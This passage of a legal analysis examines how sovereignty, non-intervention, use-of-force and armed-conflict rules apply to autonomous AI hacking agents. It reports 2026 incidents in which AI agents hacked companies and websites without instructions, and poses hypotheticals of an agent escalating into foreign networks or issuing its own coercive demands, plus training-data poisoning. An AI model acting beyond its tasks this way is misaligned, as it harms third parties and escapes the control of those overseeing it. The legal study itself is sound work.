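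|---|---|---|
| Vague law | What counts as "excessive" harm to civilians, or a "feasible" precaution | In any armed conflict |
| Cyberspace | Soldiers and civilians share networks, and operations may disable systems without breaking them | In cyber operations that people run |
| AI itself | Users cannot see why a system acts as it does, and it may change after lawyers have reviewed it | In drones and targeting software |

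Pouw and Pijpers consider the vagueness a strength, because abstract rules can cover weapons their drafters never imagined. They also think it imprecise to treat AI as uniquely problematic in cyber operations when a drone raises the same questions. They do, however, consider the combination of the three layers new, and its effect on the law depends on how a state uses AI and on whether the operation counts as an attack.

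Pouw and Pijpers give the example of two allied states, A and B, that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds and exploits many targets without human intervention. It disables military systems, but the disruption spreads to civilian ones, with severe consequences. State A regards this as an attack and must apply the rules on targeting. State B regards it as an ordinary military operation, to which those rules do not apply, though it still has a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Pouw and Pijpers worry that states will design operations to stay just below the threshold of an attack, until the law has been "hollowed out from below".

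Much of this example does not depend on AI. Lawyers have disagreed for years about whether disabling a computer is an attack, and two states could take opposite views of malware that people had guided. But with an autonomous agent, nobody is watching as the disruption spreads. People directing an operation can notice that a hospital uses the same network and stop, whatever they think "attack" means. An autonomous agent will stop only if its designers prepared it to recognise such a case.

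By taking the layers away one at a time, Pouw and Pijpers can show that each difficulty is old, but not that the difficulties are manageable together. Soldiers and their advisers can work with vague rules because they use judgement in particular cases. Sze Hong Lam concluded that AI systems might be designed to follow treaties directly where the rules were clear and stable, but that the law of armed conflict was too ambiguous to encode fully. The flexibility that Pouw and Pijpers value when people apply the rules therefore becomes a problem when a machine has to apply them. Pouw and Pijpers's analysis is preliminary, and the book that is to contain the full version was still forthcoming in July 2026, according to Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák (2026) in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*.

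### From rules that apply to rules that suffice

The last step in the argument is the weakest. If lawyers judge operations by their effects, and AI produces only familiar effects, then the existing rules apply to AI-enabled operations. But the rules could still work less well than before, because some of them may depend on operations being few, slow or supervised by people.

Scale can cause trouble in two ways. First, there may be many more violations of a clear rule. Some of the workshop's participants feared this when they said that operations might happen faster than states could fix their systems. This is a serious practical problem, but a law against theft does not become inadequate when thefts increase. The second problem is more damaging to the argument. If lawyers assess each operation separately, a state could send an agent against a thousand companies and stay below a rule's severity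 threshold every time. Lawyers could respond by adding up the harm from related intrusions, but the manual's drafters would need to find support for that reading in what states say and do.

Speed can also weaken the duty to take precautions, because a commander must take only those that are feasible, and on common interpretations fewer are feasible when events move quickly. According to Klonowska, it may therefore sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI system's output without checking it. But if a state adopts faster systems, it has less time for precautions partly because of its own choice. Klonowska also reports a concern that people will skip checks out of habit even when they have time. Maria Tolppa of the CCDCOE argues in the Lieber Institute's *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a human "in the loop" does not solve this unless that person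 has enough time, information, understanding and authority to reject the system's recommendation.

The objection that systems change after legal review is a less serious problem for the argument. Tolppa's answer is to review a system again after an update, after retraining or before use in a new setting. A state could do that under the existing duty to review new weapons if it read the duty broadly. Repeating the review would probably help less with an agent that adapts during a single operation.

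Several defenders of the existing law consider it sufficient only if armed forces build testing, monitoring and review procedures, many of which do not yet exist. Wobma and colleagues write that AI does not make the law obsolete but "changes the conditions in which that law must operate". Tolppa thinks the present framework is adequate, but "only if its rules are translated into practice". Klonowska expects commanders to struggle to judge whether a tool is lawful to use until there are better safeguards and ways to monitor it.

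There are reasons to doubt that they will do so quickly. Sullivan, whose Lawfare author page (*Scott Sullivan*) describes him as a drafter of the manual and its primary technology adviser, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) that AI may be a normal technology in business but is not one in the military, where others bear the consequences and secrecy is the default. Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether a state has tested an agent properly, or at all. Liivoja considers broad treaty reform unrealistic for now, which is a good reason to get as much as possible out of the existing rules but is not evidence that they are enough.

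The participants who wanted to revisit the conclusion have a stronger case now than in November 2025. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute has raised its estimate of how fast agents are improving, and agents have got through its hardest simulated network given only an objective. Such agents remove the person on whom many of the rules rely, although their effects are still not of a new kind. The drafters have at least until 2027 to ask, for each rule, who is supposed to exercise the judgement it requires in an autonomous cyber operation. If nobody is, a rule that put a person back would be *lex ferenda* unless states already accepted it as law.

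## Peacetime limits when an AI agent breaks into foreign systems

Most hacking between states takes place outside armed conflict. Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) describes the vast majority of it as persistent, low-level intrusion that falls short of a use of force. Three prohibitions in Tallinn 2.0 can apply to peacetime operations: a state must not violate another state's sovereignty (Rule 4), intervene in its affairs (Rule 66) or use force against it (Rules 68 and 69). The manual offers little direct guidance on AI agents. According to Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), its definitions acknowledge that worms and "software agents" can operate autonomously, but it does not examine the legal implications.

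One example can test all three rules. State A uses an AI agent to defend its government's networks, and the agent's only instruction is to stop an intrusion. The agent traces the intruder to servers at a hosting company in State B, breaks into the company's systems and disables the servers. Those servers also run a hospital's booking system, so the hospital cannot make or look up appointments for two days. Nobody in State A knew about the hospital or told the agent to leave the home network. Assume that the agent's act legally counts as State A's own and that State A cannot justify it as a lawful reply to the intrusion.

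### Violating sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own territory. Under Rule 4, violating another state's sovereignty is itself unlawful. Britain rejects this, so a British lawyer would start with the rule against intervention. For states that accept Rule 4, the hard question is when an operation violates sovereignty. In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Schmitt and Vihul (2017) call the choice of criteria for deciding this politically delicate and perhaps the most operationally relevant legal issue in the field.

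An operation can violate sovereignty by causing effects on another state's territory, whether the affected computers belong to the government or to a company. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, finds agreement that physical damage or injury is enough if it is more than trivial. The prevailing view is that a permanent loss of function is also enough, as is an effect that forces the owner to repair or replace hardware. For example, a 2012 operation against the oil company Saudi Aramco affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives.

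There is no consensus below that level. According to the commentary on Rule 4, the experts disagreed about whether deleting data, or causing a temporary but significant loss of function, would also violate sovereignty. States disagree too. France regards any cyberattack on French digital systems as a violation. Schmitt calls this position extremely broad and expects other states to avoid it because it could outlaw their own operations. New Zealand holds that not every unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty.

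A state can also violate sovereignty by interfering with or usurping an inherently governmental function, even if it causes no damage. Schmitt defines such a function as one that only a state may perform or authorise others to perform, such as collecting taxes, holding elections and enforcing the law. An agent that disrupts the computers of one candidate's campaign interferes with an election even if they work again the next day. An AI agent that police use to collect evidence against criminals from servers abroad usurps the other state's power to enforce the law there.

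Schmitt concludes that autonomy does not alter either test, because legality depends on an operation's effect, not the tool used. That seems right, but autonomy does affect how easily a state can break the law. Lawyers distinguish passive defence, which works inside the defender's own network, from active defence, which reaches into other people's systems. A firewall is passive and will hardly ever violate sovereignty, while a "hack-back" against the machines an attack comes from is active and often may. Unlike a firewall, an agent told to stop an intrusion can switch from passive to active defence if blocking the traffic fails and it has the skills to follow the intruder. State A can therefore move from an almost always lawful activity to a legally risky one without any official deciding to do so.

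### Intervening in a state's affairs

Rule 66 prohibits a state from intervening, by cyber or other means, in the internal or external affairs of another. States dispute this rule far less than the one on sovereignty, and a UN group of governmental experts confirmed in 2015 that the prohibition on intervention applies to cyber operations. The International Court of Justice set out the two elements of prohibited intervention in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government.

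The operation must first concern a matter that international law leaves each state free to decide, which lawyers call the *domaine réservé*. The court's examples include choosing a political or economic system and making foreign policy. The category is wider than inherently governmental functions. Private institutions teach students in many countries, so teaching is not inherently governmental there, but each state may still decide how to regulate higher education.

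The operation must also be coercive. Haataja (2024) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence* that most of the Tallinn experts defined coercion as an act designed to deprive a state of its freedom of choice, so that it involuntarily acts or refrains from acting. A minority thought it was enough that the act had the effect of depriving the state of control over the matter. Australia's published position is close to the minority view.

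A state's agent uses coercion if it alters the vote count in an election. Spreading false stories before the election is not necessarily coercive, because voters can still decide and merely influencing a choice is not coercion.

Defensive agents will rarely break this rule. Schmitt reasons that a state has no reserved domain in the hacking it does abroad, because international law already governs what it may do on other states' territory. A hack-back that only stops such hacking therefore does not take away a choice that the law protects. His argument fits a hack-back against the state responsible for the intrusion, but it fits less well where the intruder has only rented a server in a third country, as may have happened in State B. The better argument in that case is that State A was not trying to make State B decide anything.

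### Using force

Rule 68 applies the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force to cyber operations. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the *Nicaragua* judgment, where the court used it to identify armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, which entitle a state to defend itself by force. The experts also applied it to the lower threshold for a use of force.

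Schmitt (2017) reports in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* that the experts agreed on some cases. They considered operations causing physical damage or injury to be unambiguous uses of force. By analogy with *Nicaragua*, they also agreed that a state does not use force by merely funding a group that carries out forceful cyber operations, but does if it gives the group malware and the training to use it. Giving such a group a hacking agent would probably be closer to the second case, although an agent may need so little training that the comparison is imperfect.

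For operations that cause no physical harm, the experts found no clear line. They instead listed factors, based on an approach Schmitt had proposed in 1999, that states might consider:

- **Severity:** how serious, widespread and lasting the harm is.
- **Immediacy:** how soon the consequences appear.
- **Directness:** how short the chain of causes is between the operation and the harm.
- **Invasiveness:** how far the operation intrudes into protected systems.
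- **Measurability:** how easily anyone can identify and count the effects.
- **Military character:** how closely the operation is connected with military activity.
- **State involvement:** how closely a state is connected with the operation.
- **Presumptive legality:** whether the act belongs to a type that the law generally permits, such as propaganda or espionage.

The list is not exhaustive and has no scoring system, so a lawyer can use it to argue about a borderline case but not to settle one. It is closer to a forecast of how governments will react than to a legal test, which is odd for a restatement of existing law.

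Autonomy makes directness harder to judge. An agent may choose and take hundreds of steps between an official's order and the harm. If a person freely chose one of those steps, a lawyer could argue that this person caused the later harm. The same argument would be weak for software because, as Schmitt writes, autonomous systems are not independent actors in the legal system. The agent's choices are probably better understood as part of State A's operation, although the chain of steps can still become so long that the harm is remote.

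### Whether the state must have intended the result

AI agents have already carried out cyber operations that nobody ordered. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (Tsvetelina van Benthem, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes several. In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that develops computational tools. News reports in September revealed that other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for AI agents, and that one had hacked an Australian government website without instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that a Claude model had hacked three companies during training, then reported a fourth incident. Van Benthem asks what would follow if a state's defensive AI interfered with another state in this way, and whether breaching the duty to respect sovereignty requires any intent.

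The law of state responsibility has no general rule on whether a breach requires a mental element, such as intent. In its commentary to the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, the International Law Commission says the answer depends on the individual rule. Genocide, for instance, requires an intent to destroy a group. Where a rule has no mental element, the Commission considers only what the state did. A mental element can also be implicit, so a lawyer has to look beyond the wording of the rule.

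The Tallinn experts agreed in the commentary that an operation violates sovereignty if it has consequences of the necessary kind, even if the state did not intend them. Schmitt gives the example of a state that sends an autonomous tool only to map a foreign network, but the tool unexpectedly damages it. Lawyers generally regard the mapping alone as lawful espionage. On Schmitt's analysis, the damage would violate sovereignty if it was serious enough.

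Haataja reaches the same conclusion about force, using the example of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant and that researchers discovered in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it. Stuxnet worked without real-time control, but it followed fixed instructions based on detailed knowledge of the plant's machines, so it did nothing when it spread to computers in other countries. Haataja imagines an AI version that receives only the goal of disrupting the centrifuges and works out the steps itself. If it wrecked equipment in a third country, the state that launched it would have used force against that country, even though the launching state's officials had not intended this.

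A lawyer might object to Haataja's view by arguing that force, like coercion, requires intent, since the *Nicaragua* judgment treats armed force as a particularly obvious form of coercion. Haataja replies that most states judge an operation by its scale and effects. But some official statements mention intent. Harold Koh, then legal adviser at the US State Department, included "effects and intent" among the factors to consider in a 2012 speech, and the criteria in the CCDCOE's *Use of force* include an operation's "actual or intended effects". These statements are compatible with Haataja's view if an intention to cause a disaster could make a failed operation more serious, but the lack of that intention would not excuse an operation that causes one.

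The best argument for disregarding intent is that victims should not bear the loss from an accident they had no part in. A state owes reparation only for a wrongful act, so excusing State A for an honest mistake would leave that loss with the victims in State B. Schmitt adds that the less control a state exercises over an operation, the more logical it is for that state to carry the risk. This is persuasive, but mainly as a reason for states to adopt the rule. Schmitt predicts that states will refuse to accept mistake as an excuse for violating sovereignty, and he admits that the law on mistakes is unsettled. In human rights law and the law of armed conflict, an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts can excuse a state. State A could argue that the same should apply here, and there is too little state practice to prove that argument wrong.

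### Foreseeability in place of intent

Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Law School, argued in March 2026 that the law was gradually moving from intent towards the objective standards of effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. Often nobody can reconstruct why a machine-learning system acted as it did, so a test that depends on intent may require information that does not exist.

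His alternative is close to Buchan's test, described earlier, since it depends on whether the state caused the harm and could reasonably have foreseen it. Marques adds that a state cannot easily blame an adversary who manipulated its system with a well-documented technique such as data poisoning. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation.

Marques presents foreseeability as a way to keep states accountable. It is stricter than a test of intent but more lenient than Schmitt's reading of the sovereignty rule, under which a state may be in breach even if the consequences were unforeseeable. Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia proposes a third standard for decisions to use force. She finds very little international law on how careful a state must be, and argues that states must at least act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable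 way.

Experts broadly agree that a state can break the rules on sovereignty and force without meaning to. They disagree about whether a state that took care can also break them. Suppose State A tested its agent for months, and the agent then reached the hosting company in a way that no expert had thought possible. On Schmitt's view, State A would still be responsible for violating sovereignty if the effects were serious enough. If the effects amounted to force, State A might not be responsible under Marques's, Buchan's or Deeks's test.

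The incidents of 2026 weaken this defence, but much depends on how precisely the state had to foresee the harm. State A could not have predicted that its agent would disable this hospital's bookings, but it could easily have predicted that a hosting company's servers would have other customers, some of which might provide important services. If foreseeing that general type of harm is enough, few states that let an agent hack back will be able to call the result unforeseeable. Marques's use of Stuxnet suggests that he would take this approach, because he treats the malware's spread beyond its target as foreseeable on the ground that some forms of malware carry that risk by nature.

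### Why coercion needs a purpose

Lawyers cannot identify an intervention from damage alone, because intervention requires coercion. Schmitt gives the example of a state that secretly uses ransomware against another country's only international port. The state does not intervene in the country's affairs if it just wants money, however much trade suffers, but it does if it wants to force the country to ship goods through its own logistics network. The second case is an intervention because the attacker is trying to take a protected decision away from the government, even though the software, the port and the length of the closure could be identical in both cases.

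Schmitt regards intent as an implied element of intervention. Without this requirement, the rule would cover many accidents. He describes a state that uses an autonomous tool to steal vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and close temporarily to check their data, which delays the vaccine. The theft has affected how another country handles the pandemic, a matter that country is free to decide. But the state that stole the research wanted only a copy and did not seek the delay, so the delay alone would not amount to intervention.

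The intent to coerce concerns the state's aim, not each technical step. Haataja argues that Stuxnet was an intervention against Iran because its makers wanted to stop Iran from running its enrichment programme, a choice that belonged to Iran. It was an intervention even though Iran was unaware of the operation. If the malware had accidentally disrupted enrichment in other countries, that would not have been an intervention against them. A state that gives an agent a coercive goal therefore cannot escape the rule by leaving the methods to the agent. A failed attempt at coercion can still be a prohibited intervention.

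Foreseeability cannot easily replace purpose here. A government that raises its interest rates can foresee that its neighbours may have to change theirs, but it does not coerce them. Marques's argument about missing evidence is also weaker for this rule, because the relevant purpose is that of the officials who launched the agent, and investigators can look for it in their orders and their response to the results. The rule is harder to apply when officials give a vague order because they expect the agent to find a coercive solution. They know what will probably happen but have not ordered it, and neither Schmitt nor Haataja explains whether that knowledge is enough.

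### Changing the harm at the hosting company

The table varies the facts of the example one at a time. The entries apply the views described above, and "disputed" marks questions on which the Tallinn experts or states disagree. The sovereignty column leaves aside the British view that no such rule exists.

| What the agent does in State B | Sovereignty | Intervention | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the intruder but disables nothing | Disputed, though few states would find a breach | No | No |
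| Disables the servers for two days, after which they restart normally | Disputed | No | Almost certainly not |
| Ruins several servers, which the company has to replace | Breach | No | Uncertain, because the damage is physical but small |
| Interrupts a government's emergency vaccination campaign for two days | Probably a breach, even if the servers restart | No | Probably not |
| Keeps the servers offline, on officials' orders, to make State B change its health policy | Probably a breach | Yes | Probably not |
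| Stops bookings at every hospital in the country for weeks, with no physical damage | Probably a breach | No | Disputed |
| Shuts down life-support equipment and kills patients | Breach | No | Yes |

In the original example, the only serious charge against State A is that it violated sovereignty. The experts could not agree on cases like this one, where the servers were unusable for two days but needed no new parts. The CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* likewise finds no agreement on the criteria or the threshold for remote operations generally, and it recommends a case-by-case assessment. State B could argue that losing a hospital's bookings for two days is a significant loss of function, even if it is temporary. State A could reply that most lawyers who treat loss of function as a breach mean permanent loss.

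State B might do better to rely on governmental functions, where it does not have to prove damage. It is doubtful that an ordinary booking system qualifies, particularly at a private hospital, because private bodies may run hospitals too. However, the commentary on Rule 4 mentions the delivery of social services, which would help State B if the hospital belonged to a public health service. The case would be much stronger if the system managed vaccinations in an emergency, since Schmitt considers responding to a pandemic inherently governmental.

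The agent may also have taken over a governmental function, even if it did not affect the hospital. If the intruder was a criminal and State A's police were running the agent, breaking into the company to disable the criminal's servers was law enforcement on State B's territory. Unless State B consented, Schmitt would regard that as a breach. It is less clear whether a network-defence agency is enforcing the law when it does the same thing to protect its own computers.

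Two other facts could affect the sovereignty claim. First, State B may have designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, as Britain did in 2024. Van Benthem thinks such a designation may affect how sovereignty obligations apply. It would at least show how important State B considered the servers, although a state can hardly tighten the legal limits on other states just by amending its own list. Second, the hospital might be in a third country, State C, with its data stored in State B. Because the servers would then be outside State C's territory, Schmitt considers it unsettled whether State A would have violated State C's sovereignty by interfering with its governmental functions.

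The difficult cases on the use of force involve harm to patients. An agent that switches off a ventilator causes injury directly, but if it only disables the booking system, a patient may miss an urgent appointment and die a week later. The experts agreed that an operation causing injury is a use of force, but in the booking case the death also depends on how ill the patient was and whether the hospital had paper records, so the directness factor favours State A. State B would have a better argument if the agent had disabled the system that assigns ambulances, because a delay of minutes can kill and an official could foresee that.

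The nationwide shutdown has no physical effects, so whether it counts as force depends on how a government weighs the factors. Severity and measurability would favour calling it force, since millions of people might lose appointments and the health ministry could count them. If State A's military ran the agent, its military character would also favour calling it force. But a lawyer could object that bombs and missiles do not typically produce a backlog of appointments, so the effects are not comparable to those of conventional force. The Tallinn experts did not agree on an answer to this.

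Under the majority's definition of coercion, the operation does not become an intervention, however much harm it causes. Under the minority's definition, State B has a stronger argument that the nationwide shutdown was an intervention, because its government would have lost control over part of its health system. Even then, Haataja reads the manual as requiring that State A intended to coerce.

The agent could also come up with the coercion itself. Suppose it locks the hospital's servers and tells State B's government that it will release them once State B changes its rules on renting servers to foreigners. This plan is coercive, but no official in State A made it. Since Schmitt and Haataja treat autonomous systems as tools, the agent's plan is not automatically the state's intent, and State A may not have intervened when the agent sent the message. If State A's officials then read the message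 and leave the servers locked, they are using the pressure themselves, and State B can reasonably claim that they have adopted the agent's purpose.

Haataja recommends limits that would make such cases less likely, such as software that erases itself after a set period and restrictions on where it can spread. The simplest limit would have been to confine State A's agent to State A's own network unless an official approved letting it leave. None of the three rules requires that approval, but without it State A's legal position depends on who else was renting the servers.

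## Attack, civilian data and precautions in armed conflict

When two states are at war, the law of armed conflict limits what each may do to the other's computers. Its most detailed protections for civilians apply only when an operation is an "attack", so a military lawyer advising on an AI hacking agent must first decide what that word means.

Under Article 49(1) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, attacks are "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. Computer code is not violent in the everyday sense, so the Tallinn experts defined cyber attacks by their effects. Under Rule 92 of Tallinn 2.0, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

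If a cyber operation is an attack, the attacker may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The attacker must also avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions to spare them. If the operation is not an attack, most of these rules do not apply. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, list actions that armies may lawfully take against civilians in war, including gathering intelligence, requisitioning property and jamming communications. They doubt that any step in the legal analysis of a wartime cyber operation matters more than deciding whether it is an attack.

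Suppose an army gives an AI agent the objective of stopping the enemy's supply trains. The railway company's computers schedule both military and passenger traffic. The agent might crash the scheduling software for a day, ruin the controllers that work the signals, or delete the freight records. If it made two trains collide, every expert would call that an attack, but the other three cases are harder to classify.

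### When a computer stops working but nothing breaks

A majority of the Tallinn experts counted loss of function as damage if the owner had to replace physical components to get the system working again, but they disagreed about how much function a system had to lose and what other kinds of repair would be enough. A minority thought that loss of function alone could never be damage.

The component test stays close to the ordinary meaning of damage, and investigators can apply it easily afterwards. But its results can be arbitrary. If the agent corrupts the software in two signal controllers, the trains stop in both cases, but engineers may be able to reload the software in one and have to replace a chip in the other, only because the manufacturers built them differently.

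The test is also hard to apply before an autonomous operation. The army ordered the agent to stop trains without saying how, so the agent may choose after launch whether to crash the software or ruin the hardware. Because Rule 92 depends on what effects can reasonably be expected, a careful lawyer would treat the whole operation as an attack if the agent was likely to carry out its order by ruining hardware.

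Most governments have not said what makes a cyber operation an attack, and the ones that have taken a position disagree. Israel holds that an operation must involve physical damage to count. France counts an operation as an attack if its targets "no longer provide the service for which they were implemented", even temporarily. Australia says a cyber operation must reach the same threshold as a conventional attack, which could support either view.

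The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* is the main reference for American military lawyers, and they disagree about what test, if any, it contains for deciding when a cyber operation is an attack. In her report for the Lieber Institute, Bobenrieth reads section 16.3 to mean that a cyber operation is an attack if the same effects, caused by traditional physical means, would count as a use of force. A year earlier, Bobenrieth and Watts had concluded that the manual's cyber chapter offered no specific criteria for identifying an attack.

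The earlier reading is probably better. The US Department of Defense's chapter *Cyber Operations* (2015) covers the law on resort to force in section 16.3 and the conduct of hostilities in section 16.5. The two bodies of law deal with different questions, and applying the test from the first to the second would bring in all the uncertainty about what counts as force.

The Manual is clearer about what is not an attack. Bobenrieth and Watts find that it excludes operations with only temporary or reversible effects, such as defacing websites or disrupting internet services. An army may direct such operations at civilians, but only when militarily necessary. This could easily confuse American commanders, because a 2023 US Army publication uses "attack" for disrupting or manipulating an enemy's data as well as destroying it.

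The table applies these views to the railway. It assumes that nobody could foresee injuries or physical destruction as a further result.

| View | Scheduling software crashes for a day | Signal controllers need new parts | Freight records deleted, machines intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the Tallinn experts | Not an attack | Attack | Not an attack |
| Israel | Not an attack | Attack only if the parts are physically damaged | Not an attack |
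| France | Attack | Attack | Attack if the service stops |
| *Law of War Manual* | Not an attack | Unclear | Unclear if the company has no copies |

### Whether data is an "object"

The last column of the table also depends on a dispute over whether data is an "object". Additional Protocol I protects civilian objects, so if data is one, an army that deletes civilian records destroys something the treaty protects. Otherwise, the army has damaged nothing the treaty protects unless the deletion has further effects.

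In the commentary to Rule 100, the majority of the Tallinn experts concluded that data is not an "object" because it is intangible and therefore falls outside the ordinary meaning of the word. This reading follows the words that states agreed to. It also avoids an awkward result, since if all data were an object, deleting one civilian's holiday photographs could be an attack.

A minority of the experts thought that at least some data could be an object. The best argument for their view is that the treaty is meant to spare civilians, who now depend on data as they once depended on paper. A soldier who burns a paper land registry destroys an object, and the owners are no better off if an AI agent wipes an electronic one.

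As a compromise, some lawyers have proposed protecting only data essential to civilians. In her workshop report for the Lieber Institute, Klonowska calls this impractical and points out that it would be hard to tell when data stopped being essential and lost its protection. Another approach separates "process data", which includes AI models, from "content data", which includes the material they learn from.

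Under the majority view, the rule against attacking civilian objects does not prevent the agent from deleting a country's pension records, even if the pension office has no copies. But if the agent wipes hospital records of patients' allergies, the operation is an attack because people may foreseeably die. An army must also take constant care to spare civilians in all its operations.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 might also help protect data. They forbid an army to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. According to Bobenrieth and Watts, the *Law of War Manual* treats this rule as relevant to cyber operations below the level of attack, but does not explain whether disrupting or manipulating data counts as destruction. They add that lawyers usually apply the rule to property already under an army's control. An AI agent with administrator rights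 arguably gives an army that control over a database, even with no soldiers nearby.

Poisoned training data is harder to fit into these rules than deleted records. Suppose the agent adds false examples to the training data for the railway's fault-detection model. The original data is still there and the computers still work. According to research Klonowska cites, even a small amount of malicious data can poison a language model. Under the majority view, only the later effects determine whether this is an attack. The army has launched an attack if it could expect the model to miss a fault and a train to derail as a result, but probably not if it expected only delays.

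This relies heavily on foresight, but the workshop's participants agreed that the effects of sabotaging an enemy's AI system could be hard to predict. Protecting only process data might not solve the problem, because an army forbidden to delete a civilian model could still claim to be free to corrupt the data for the model's next version.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is trying to persuade states and hacker groups to interpret existing law as protecting civilian data, according to its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI. It adds that states would need new rules if they interpreted the existing ones so narrowly that civilians lost protection. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* reports that the organisation is particularly worried about operations that cause no physical damage.

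### The precautions in Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions an attacker must take. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. The 2013 Tallinn Manual, edited by Schmitt, has a separate rule for each precaution.

An agent can act within seconds on what it finds, but a whole operation may last much longer. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test usually needed many hours, which is long enough for an officer to approve a few important steps, though not every command. An army that leaves people out of such an operation therefore does so by choice, while a defender whose systems must respond to an intrusion immediately has less choice.

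The attacker must do everything feasible to check that a target is a military objective. This is already difficult in cyberspace, as Pouw and Pijpers explain in their article for the Lieber Institute. An internet address does not show who uses the machine behind it, the same server may carry military and civilian traffic, and its function can change. Officers can verify the railway's scheduling server before launch. But the agent may discover that a contractor's server also controls the trains and disable it seconds later, without any officer knowing that the server existed or checking whose it was.

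The US Department of Defense says it revised its Manual in 2023 to describe a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Engineers could build a similar presumption into an agent by forbidding it to damage any machine it cannot identify. The agent could still move through the network, because passing through a computer without damaging it is not an attack. An officer could let the agent explore alone and require it to seek approval only before doing damage.

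The attacker must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. A commander can make part of this decision before launch, for example by using an agent to stop trains instead of a missile, since the agent may well cause less civilian harm. But the agent then decides whether to crash the software or ruin the controllers, and it may choose to ruin them because the effect lasts longer. The commander would have to rank the methods in advance, for example by telling the agent to use reversible ones first.

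The attacker must not proceed if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander can estimate both for the route the planners expect. If the agent finds another route through a system that also dispatches ambulances, that estimate no longer applies, and nobody makes a new one. The agent may be able to count the ambulances, but it may lack current information about how much the army still needs the trains stopped, because the battle may have changed since launch.

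The dispute over loss of function matters here too. The treaty's calculation covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. If a crashed computer does not count as damaged, a lawyer can leave it out, even when the operation as a whole is clearly an attack. A commander could then stop every passenger train in the country for a week and record no civilian harm, unless the stoppage was likely to hurt someone.

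The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm will be excessive. With an autonomous agent, the warning sign may appear only in a log that no one is reading. An alarm and a stop button would help if the agent stayed in contact with its operators, but an agent inside an isolated network may have no connection to them. It would then need instructions to stop by itself when it detected certain signs, such as medical software. A person watching the attack might recognise a sign that the designers had not thought to list.

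People can therefore take many of these precautions before launch, but they then have to predict situations that, under the treaty, they are supposed to judge as they arise. The more freedom the agent has, the less reliable their predictions will be, so the most useful precaution may be to limit its targets, methods and running time.

### Allies who classify the same malware differently

In Pouw and Pijpers's example, two allies use the same adaptive malware but disagree about whether the operation is an attack. The disagreement matters so much because State A, which calls it an attack, must take all the precautions above, while State B, which does not, owes civilians only constant care, a much less specific duty.

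The example is realistic because, judging by their published positions, France would probably side with State A, and Israel would probably side with State B unless the malware caused physical damage. Each could act in good faith even if the same program caused the same harm in both cases.

Joint operations make this harder. The panel in Bobenrieth's Lieber Institute report concluded that a state keeps its own legal obligations when it acquires an AI system from an ally or relies on intelligence produced by an ally's system. If State B's agent gives State A a list of servers to disable, State A must still verify them itself. It may struggle to do so if State B never recorded why its agent chose them.

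The simplest solution is for allies to follow the stricter view whenever they work together. Otherwise, the state that holds the stricter view would risk helping with operations it considers unlawful. But the state with the more permissive view would have to give up some freedom, which it may be unwilling to do.

### What a commander answers for

If the agent causes an unlawful disaster, a court may ask whether its commander committed a crime. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control troops who had violated the laws of war, in a case that is still controversial. According to Bobenrieth's summary, Article 86 of Additional Protocol I now makes commanders criminally responsible for subordinates' breaches that they knew or should have known about. The *Law of War Manual* requires commanders to take reasonable measures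 to prevent such violations.

Command responsibility fits AI agents badly because it normally involves a subordinate who breaks the law and a commander who fails to prevent it. A machine cannot commit a crime, so if no person committed one either, the doctrine may provide no basis for holding the commander responsible. Prosecutors would have a better case if they treated the agent as a weapon and focused on the commander's own decision to use it. They might then have to prove that the commander intended an unlawful attack or knowingly accepted the risk of one, which could be difficult if the agent had passed its tests.

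The panel thought commanders should watch for signs that an AI system was not behaving as intended and decide in real time whether its use was still lawful. A commander who launches an agent with no way to monitor it cannot do this. Launching it that way could itself be evidence of fault, particularly now that agents are known to have gone beyond their tasks.

The ICRC also insists that people stay legally responsible, and argues that AI should support human decisions about force, not replace them. The US government agrees at least about responsibility. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security in June 2026 that keeps commanders at every level personally accountable.

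### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

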